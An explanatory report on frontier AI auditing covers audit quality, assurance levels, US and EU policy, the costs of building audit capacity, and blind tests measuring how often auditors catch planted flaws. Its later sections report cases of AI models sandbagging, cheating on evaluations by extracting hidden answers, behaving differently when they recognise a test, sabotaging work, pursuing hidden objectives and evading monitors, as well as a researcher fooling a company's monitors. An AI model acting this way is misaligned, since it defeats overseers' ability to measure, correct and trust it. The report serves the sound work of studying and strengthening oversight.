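# Auditing frontier AI: what auditors can detect, and how strong an audit must be to deter unsafe deployment

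## What a frontier AI audit is and what makes one good

A frontier AI audit is an outside check of a leading AI developer's systems, practices and safety claims, by people who can see information the developer does not publish. The idea comes from older industries, where accountants inspect a company's books and laboratories test consumer goods, and investors and shoppers rely on the verdict without seeing the evidence. AI companies have mostly tested their own models, and outsiders checking the results have usually had access only to the public product.

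*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a system can leave the category as it ages. The paper defines a developer as a company that trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends one, for instance with further training or new tools, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. An auditor is a third party that verifies particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluates the company's systems and conduct against a standard. Both tasks require non-public information, so probing a public chatbot, though useful, isn't an audit in this sense. The paper mostly leaves aside models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, since access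 and safeguards work differently there.

### Procedures, effects and failures

What an auditor looks at limits what it can find. The usual way of classifying audits comes from *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

- **Governance audits** check whether an organisation has the right policies and has followed them. The auditor reads impact assessments and sign-off records, and asks whether the human overseer really scrutinises what the system recommends.
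- **Empirical audits** measure what a system does to people, working from its inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, compared an algorithm's predictions of who would reoffend with what happened over the next two years. Britain's advertising regulator created fake child profiles to see whether they received gambling ads.
- **Technical audits** look "under the bonnet", at the data, the code, the training method and how the system behaves under stress tests.

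*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) argues that governance audits are the most common kind in regulation, but that only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence of danger. That seems right, because a company can complete every item on its release checklist and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon, if the tests on the checklist were poor. Governance evidence is more limited, but it helps an auditor judge how far to trust everything else the company hands over. For example, if staff say in interviews that they often cut corners, the auditor knows where to investigate further.

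Empirical audits are poorly suited to harms that are large and rare, because they rely on evidence from real use. ProPublica's method needed two years of data on real defendants. Waiting for similar evidence that a model can help with a biological attack would be too dangerous, so frontier AI audits rely mostly on tests that try to provoke the failure before it happens in the real world. Bova gives the example of METR, a non-profit research organisation that tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could carry out a plan to replicate themselves. The models did not complete the plan but managed many of the steps.

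Bova classifies METR's work as a technical audit, but METR studied the models' behavior rather than their code or weights, which makes it close to an empirical audit under the British regulators' definitions. The label matters less than whether someone competent ran the system and tried hard to elicit the dangerous behavior.

### Discovery and reporting

Accounting researchers have argued for decades about what makes an audit good. The definition most useful here is Linda DeAngelo's, from 1981. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name it as one of the two most cited; the other, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", is hard to put a number on. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote DeAngelo's wording: audit quality is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach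 in the client's accounting system and also report it. In symbols:

audit quality = P(discovers the problem) × P(reports it, once discovered)

As an invented example, an auditor that finds 60% of serious problems and reports 90% of those it finds has a quality of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A developer with a serious problem therefore has a 46% chance that the audit won't report it. If the auditor were perfectly honest and reported every problem it found, its quality would rise only to 0.60. If it instead found 90% of problems and still reported 90% of those, its quality would rise to 0.81. An auditor that finds only 10% of problems can't have a quality above 0.10, however honest it is.

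DeAngelo's definition uses the probability the market believes in, but safety depends on the real probability, and the two can differ a good deal when nobody has a track record. The definition also leaves out false alarms. Simunic and Stein link an auditor's credibility to the statistical power of its tests, which is the chance of detecting an error that exists. An auditor that failed every system it audited would have perfect power but would be useless or even harmful, because it would slow down developers who had done nothing wrong.

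Much of the older argument was about whether auditors would report a breach. DeAngelo reasoned that a big audit firm has more reason to be honest than a small one, because it has more clients to lose if it is caught covering up for one of them. Simunic and Stein found the link she drew between this and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. That vagueness is perhaps tolerable in accounting, because auditors share generally accepted standards and know roughly where to look.

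In frontier AI audits, finding problems is currently harder than reporting them. A dangerous capability may appear only when a skilled tester draws it out, and a model may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The riskiest system may be an internal one that the auditor has never heard of. Auditors also have few agreed standards to work from, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warned that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance. Reporting still matters, especially when the developer pays the auditor, but an auditor can only report what it has found.

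An auditor can also assess what it examined correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor may test the flagship model while the company uses a riskier research model internally. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the test. Components that each pass inspection may do harm in combination, for instance when software chains many model calls together over a long task. Or the public interface may be well defended while the model's weights are stored on a poorly secured server, from which a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company: its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

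### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit shouldn't receive the same certification. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor saw and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What escapes it | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled coaxing; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
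| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals; logs, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
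| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the system. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively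 lying to it.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to deal with lying. When the paper came out, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at the least and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its estimates of when each will be ready are marked as uncertain and depend on significant investment starting soon. They may also be a little optimistic, since some of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing. The paper recommends at least an AAL-1 audit for every frontier system, and that the leading few companies move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 is intended for extreme uses, such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

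The levels rank audits by access and effort but don't include detection rates, so a government that requires AAL-2 audits still doesn't know what share of unsafe systems those audits will catch.

### Who examines frontier models, and by what right

Only a few organisations have privileged access to frontier models. METR is one, and Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. AVERI, Brundage's institute, works on auditing methods and policy.

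In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, participation in outside assessments was voluntary and only a few developers took part. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. Those with more access depended on the developer's goodwill for it, and sometimes for money too, under confidential contracts that outsiders rarely see. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back.

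US government testers are not much better placed. A voluntary federal framework from June 2026 lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The largest change of 2026 is a promise. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

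1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

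The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding".

Deadlines followed on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. It will have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports that a roadmap for technical safety controls is due by 31 December 2026 and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

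A company meets the December deadline by signing a contract. If it signs on the last day, its board committee will have, at best, the results of a very short AAL-1 engagement when it meets a month later, because AAL-2 takes months. The published terms also set no qualifications for the auditor.

The law requires little more. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to undergo an outside audit. Congress has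 passed no comparable law, and Duball describes it as being at an impasse.

The European Union comes closest to requiring external audits. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent external evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

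### Why weak audits tend to stay weak

The ability to detect unsafe systems is scarce largely because it is expensive. The audits that give direct evidence of danger cost the most, and they need people with experience of systems so large that few outside the big AI companies have worked with them. An auditor who doesn't pay for that ability will catch few unsafe systems or none.

Bova assumes that developers can see how much effort an auditor has put in before they decide how careful to be. This is a simplification, though a company that has been through an inspection surely learns something about the inspector. A developer that expects a weak audit has little reason to give up the speed it gains by skipping precautions. One that expects a skilled audit takes the precautions, so the auditor finds almost nothing to catch. If auditors are paid for catching unsafe developers, an auditor who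 paid to become skilled then gets no reward for it. Fewer auditors invest in skill, detection stays low, and developers who see this have little reason to be careful.

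## What it costs to build the ability to audit new models

An auditor pays most of the cost of building its ability to audit before it sees a client's model. It hires people, builds tests and measures how well skilled humans do on them, which costs about the same whether it later audits one developer or thirty.

Few cost figures are public. One comes from METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), which divides METR's work into three streams: assessing each company's overall risk, measuring what models can do, and studying how well automated monitors catch misbehaving AI. METR wrote that each stream could use about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million altogether. This is a request to donors, not a record of spending, and much of the money would go to research rather than audits. It is still a fair guide to the cost of running an organisation that can test a frontier model.

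### Where the money goes

Staff are almost certainly the largest cost. Developers would gladly hire most of the people who can judge a frontier model, so an auditor has to compete with the salaries of the companies it audits. An auditor also needs many kinds of expert. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team must have every role the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. That may be too strict, but a team without a security engineer would probably miss a badly protected server.

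Computing may cost less than one would expect. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, and try it on a few practice tasks to fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, or about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but it actually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

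At an assumed price of $100 per run, 1,000 runs would cost $100,000, less than 1% of METR's $15 million. METR doesn't pay for all of its computing, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter use of their models. An auditor without such gifts would pay more, as would one that ran much longer tasks.

Tests cost more, and their price is rising. METR measures how hard a task is by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. Longer tasks therefore cost more to calibrate. Suppose three people attempt each task at $100 an hour. Calibrating a one-hour task then costs $300, and a 27-hour task costs $8,100. The best public models had reached tasks of about 27 hours when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured them for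 METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Calibrating a hundred tasks of that length would cost $810,000, not counting the cost of writing them.

Secure access takes staff time. The auditor has to set up controls for an unreleased model and protect its own tests, since a test that leaks into a model's training data is worthless. To protect developers' secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That should work, but it takes time from people who are already hard to find. The auditor may also need protection against the model it is testing. A September 2026 piece by Haskins and colleagues in METR's *Notes* describes a monitor that checks each action a model takes during an evaluation and can block it.

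An auditor can't buy more time before a release. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access through an API, the interface software uses to query a model. Those two calendar weeks are about as long as a time-horizon measurement takes when little goes wrong.

Liability is the hardest item to price. A developer may sue an auditor that leaks a secret, and victims or investors may sue an auditor that passed a system which later did harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to offer "safe harbors", which protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. Blanket immunity would remove one reason for auditors to be careful. Without a safe harbor, an auditor needs insurance, which is hard to price because insurers set premiums from past claims and frontier auditing has hardly any.

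### Why new models are hard to judge

An auditor with good staff and enough computing power still has to decide what counts as safe enough, and nobody has settled that. Krywko reports that there is no standard even for what a rigorous audit involves. METR staff contributed to two partial standards, one on what companies should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, and one on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. These standards improve the evidence, but they don't define how much help with a pathogen is too much.

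Aircraft inspectors can learn from decades of crashes, but frontier AI has fortunately had no comparable disasters. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR collected cases in which AI agents overstepped their users' limits or hid what they had done. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the cases came from developers' published reports, companies' private reports and METR's own tests. They are the start of a record, but the failures in it are small. Auditors have to guess from them what a catastrophic failure would look like, with no past catastrophes to check the guess against.

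Models also outgrow the tests. METR's original tasks mostly took humans eight hours or less, and by May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It couldn't find one, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. This is a serious problem for a safety audit, because passing every test shows only that a model is at least as capable as the tests require, and the auditor needs to know that it can't do something worse.

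Adding new tests can also change the estimates for existing models, even though the models are the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the estimated rate of progress is robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. If the human completion times were all wrong by as much as people differ from one another, each horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be 12 hours or 62. Estimates this uncertain are good enough for forecasting, but they would be a poor basis for a law that applies above a fixed threshold.

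What a model can do depends on the tools around it. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical gain between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models, rather than from better models. The post criticizes METR for not testing with these tools, which is a little unfair because METR published measurements with both in February 2026. Still, an auditor who tests a model with a basic scaffold may be judging a weaker system than customers will use a month later.

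Scores can also be too high. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. No treatment is obviously right, because counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with skill it didn't show. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat.

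Auditing is also harder because models increasingly recognise tests. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves well) with 36 of capability (what it can do) in METR's *Notes*. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well only when it recognises an alignment test would pass the audit but could still misbehave in use.

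Krywko describes related work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. He's right, but an auditor could at least use sampling to check whether its tests predict how the model behaves in use.

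Brundage and colleagues warn that an update can make even a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Publication alone can take longer than that. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, with a note referring readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

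These difficulties are getting worse. Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Where a program can check the answer, METR can keep up by writing longer tasks, at least for a while. There is no automatic way to mark work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added such tasks, and Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

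Automatic marking can also overstate a model's ability. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular automated benchmark. So the auditor needs experts to read the work, and each expert can read only a limited amount in ten days. Audits most need good measurements of abilities that depend on judgement, because these include many of the ones that worry people most, such as running a research project or deceiving an overseer.

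### What different kinds of access reveal

Queries alone can show that a danger exists, for example when a model writes a working cyberattack on request. If the model fails, the auditor learns much less, because the prompt may have been clumsy, the model's safety training may have made it refuse, or the model may have been sandbagging. OpenAI reduced the refusal problem for GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Auditors with only ordinary customer access can't get such a version, so they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

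Access to a model's workings helps auditors explain its failures. The simplest form is access to the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't strategically underperforming. The review also exposed many cases of cheating. An auditor with access to the weights could go further and retrain the model to bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

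Facts about a model's design can be just as valuable. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the design of the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they couldn't reason through many steps without writing them down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning is therefore likely to catch a model planning something complicated. METR also tested how well models did without written reasoning, but no number of queries would have established that they couldn't reason at length in secret.

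An auditor can learn from documents and staff whether it is testing the right thing. OpenAI's written answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading. METR's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model rested mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Chiodo considers people far more useful than documents. He exaggerates in claiming that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, but an auditor does need someone to point out which documents matter.

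The Frontier Risk Report shows what all of this can achieve together. METR had access to the four companies' best internal models and learned how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the depth of its access let it set this limit without the caveats of its earlier work.

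One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had, and that a current model would find it very hard to do the same because the monitors can read its reasoning. METR needed inside access to get this direct evidence about a safeguard.

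An auditor with deep access may not be free to publish what it learned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers can't check how well METR interpreted it, so they have to judge the auditor by its reputation.

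### What each client would have to pay

This report estimates the cost per client by treating METR's $15 million as the fixed yearly cost of a capable auditor whose existing tests still work. Split equally, that would be $2.5 million each for six clients, the number that signed the White House Accord, or $500,000 each for thirty.

If half the tests wear out every year and a complete new set costs $5 million, the amount METR sought for its work on capabilities, replacing half the set adds $2.5 million a year. METR's budget already covers some new tests, so this figure double-counts slightly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks will have to be about ten times longer after a year. The human time needed to calibrate a hundred of them would then cost about $8.2 million, up from the $810,000 worked out earlier, and a complete set would cost about $12.4 million.

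| Assumption | Fixed cost per year | Per client, six clients | Per client, thirty clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests still work | $15 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Half the tests replaced each year | $17.5 million | $2.9 million | $0.58 million |
| Half replaced, with tasks ten times longer | $21.2 million | $3.5 million | $0.71 million |

An auditor can avoid part of the increase by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of paying people to do it. METR already does this for some tasks, but the estimates add to the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the human completion times.

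The number of clients affects the price each one pays much more than replacing the tests does. Going from thirty clients to six multiplies the price by five, while even the most expensive replacement of tests adds only about 40%. Thirty is optimistic, since there probably aren't that many companies close enough to the frontier to need this kind of audit. Competition between auditors raises the price further. If three capable auditors share six clients equally, each has two, and each client must pay $7.5 million before any work on its model begins. A leading developer can afford that but will want a reason to pay it.

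That reason is hard to find when a cheap auditor is available. Suppose one runs published tests through the public API and charges $200,000. If investors and governments can't distinguish its report from a capable auditor's, the two reports are worth the same to the developer, and the cheap one costs $2.3 million less. Either would satisfy the published terms of the White House Accord. A developer with something to hide would choose the cheap auditor even if both charged the same. If three of the six clients switch, the capable auditor has to charge the remaining three $5 million each, which gives them more reason to leave too, a process economists call adverse selection.

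Some demand for good audits would remain, because developers want to know about flaws they can fix and a scandal would cost far more than $2.5 million. But a developer can look for flaws with its own staff. It needs an outside auditor to convince other people, and a better audit doesn't help with that if those people can't tell it's better.

METR avoids competing on price for now by doing some evaluations for free, including that of Claude Opus 5.5, which other auditors can't undercut. The amount of auditing then depends on donors. METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable release. When it last updated its time-horizon page in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published result. Government funding could fill the gap, but its effect on auditors' skill would depend on what the government paid for.

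### Whether auditing will get cheaper

Some costs will probably fall. METR has made Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, available to anyone, and at least one government unit has adopted it. Language models already help METR find suspicious runs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise material too sensitive for an auditor to read directly. They also suggest that auditors could form consortia or subcontract, so that not every firm needs its own biologists and security engineers. AI agents that complete software projects in place of human engineers should also be able to build much of an auditor's infrastructure.

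Designing the tests is harder to delegate to AI. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the proposals useful. The same Newsroom America article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. At that pace, AI-designed tests may well be useful within another year.

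The models under audit also improve over time. METR found in 2025 that models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring other models and at evading monitors. It hopes to work out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. One early result was discouraging. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor built on the far larger GPT-4o after being trained directly against it. Consortia spread the cost of expertise, but the developer has to trust each extra organisation with its secrets, and someone still has to spend weeks inside each company.

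Running any particular test will probably get cheaper quickly, but keeping up with the frontier won't, because it takes expert judgement and new tests. A slowdown in AI progress might help auditors more than any tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026 and proposed that outside evaluators working inside the companies verify it. If models improved at half the speed, each test would stay useful for about twice as long, and the same $15 million would buy a much better audit.

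## Measuring how often an auditor catches an unsafe system

A capable auditor can charge more than a cheap one only if it can show that it catches more problems. Its past audits don't show this, because nobody knows how many problems it missed. Researchers therefore plant flaws in systems themselves, so that they know which flaws are there and can count how often auditors find them.

### How a blind test works

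One team prepares a set of systems and plants a flaw in some of them, leaving the others clean. Auditors who don't know which systems are flawed then examine each one and give a verdict, ideally with the time and access they would have in a real audit. The share of flawed systems they flag is the detection rate, d, and the share of clean systems they flag is the false alarm rate. The test includes clean systems because an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging everything.

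In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind at Anthropic. They prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two that didn't. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to go through the results. The auditors could read the models' written reasoning and could write the beginning of a model's answer for it to continue.

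The researcher judged all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying the three saboteurs. On its own, the agent would have caught only the most blatant one. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

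This is a good result for the audit, but the saboteurs didn't try to hide. The auditor also worked for the developer and knew its systems better than an outside auditor usually would.

Blind tests measure whether an auditor finds a problem, but not whether it would report one at the risk of losing a client. A real auditor with the same skill could therefore have lower audit quality.

### What human teams and AI agents have caught

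In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four teams were looking for the same flaw, so the exercise shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but not how often they would find a different one.

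Human teams can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas AI agents can restart from the same point any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that attempted the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had also used the game to develop the agent, so 42% may somewhat overstate the agent's ability.

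Training-data search and interpretability tools were key to winning. Most outside evaluators have had neither.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other has the much harder task of looking for anything worrying, without a description of the problem. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a human had to review the long list of suspicious conversations it produced.

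Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to measure how much each kind of access helps an auditor. They made 56 models by planting four versions each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. Its best result was 58.0%, when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it. The scoring was lenient, because the auditor could make ten guesses per run and only one had to be right. The study included no models without a planted behaviour, so it couldn't measure the false alarm rate.

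Tools for looking inside the models did worse than the best prompting tools, and on some models worse than chat alone. The agent often had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. In one case an interpretability tool pointed to programming contests, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A different tool, a set of summaries of automated test conversations, raised the agent's successes on one behaviour from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs and lowered them on another from 60 to 37. Deeper access therefore helps only an auditor with the skill to use it, and a weak auditor can do worse when it has more to read.

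Two experiments from November 2026 included enough clean cases to measure false alarms. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 people on records of 12 sabotaged and 10 honest AI safety research projects. For each project, the auditors had the full record, the code and 90 minutes of working time, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. Each auditor then gave a probability that the project was sabotaged. When a probability of 54% or more counted as an alarm, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. When the threshold was 30%, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 73%.

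An auditor can therefore achieve almost any detection rate if false alarms don't count against it. A fairer measure is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the human auditors scored 0.59. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74, although neither model could run experiments.

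The result also depends on what counts as catching a flaw. The human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects but fully identified only 17% of the flaws they encountered. Suspicion may be enough to justify delaying a model's release, but a developer who wants to fix the flaw needs to know what it is.

AI auditors did far better in the other experiment, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026). The experiment tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, 24 with a planted flaw and 8 clean. The auditor could see only each model's predictions. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. If any listed problem counted as an alarm, the false alarm rate would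 be 88%, and an alarm would barely help distinguish flawed models from clean ones.

The lists were more useful than that suggests, because the planted flaw was nearly always the first item and a program could check each claim against the model. The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written to find those three kinds caught all 24.

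Hidden ability is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors could not reliably identify models that hid what they could do.

These rates run from 13% to 100%. Averaging them would be a mistake, and each is useful only alongside the conditions of its experiment, because the experiments differ in how large the flaws were, what the auditor could see and whether it knew what to look for.

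### A model of capability testing

Large flaws are easier to find than small ones. In Treutlein's test, the agent working alone caught only the most blatant saboteur, and the one flaw that Liu and Yang's auditor missed was the smallest of its kind. Bova, Di Stefano and Han, who also wrote *Both eyes open*, express this relationship as a formula in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

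One way to measure this is to place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, y, from harmless to very severe, and order the auditor's tests by the level of danger each can detect. A system has a true level of danger that the auditor can't see. Tests above that level find nothing, and tests below it may miss the danger because they are imperfect. The auditor's estimate is the highest level at which any test has found a danger.

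The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, r. Over a very short stretch of the scale, the chance that a test detects the danger is r times the length of the stretch. Suppose a government sets a threshold that no system should cross, and a system has gone past it. The auditor notices if at least one test between the threshold and the system's true level succeeds. To miss the crossing, it has to miss on every short stretch in between. Multiplying all those chances of missing gives an exponential, so with constant sensitivity:

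chance of noticing = 1 − exp(−r × distance past the threshold)

If r varies along the scale, the product in the brackets becomes the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. The table shows some cases with constant r.

| Distance past the threshold | Chance of noticing, r = 1 | Chance of noticing, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
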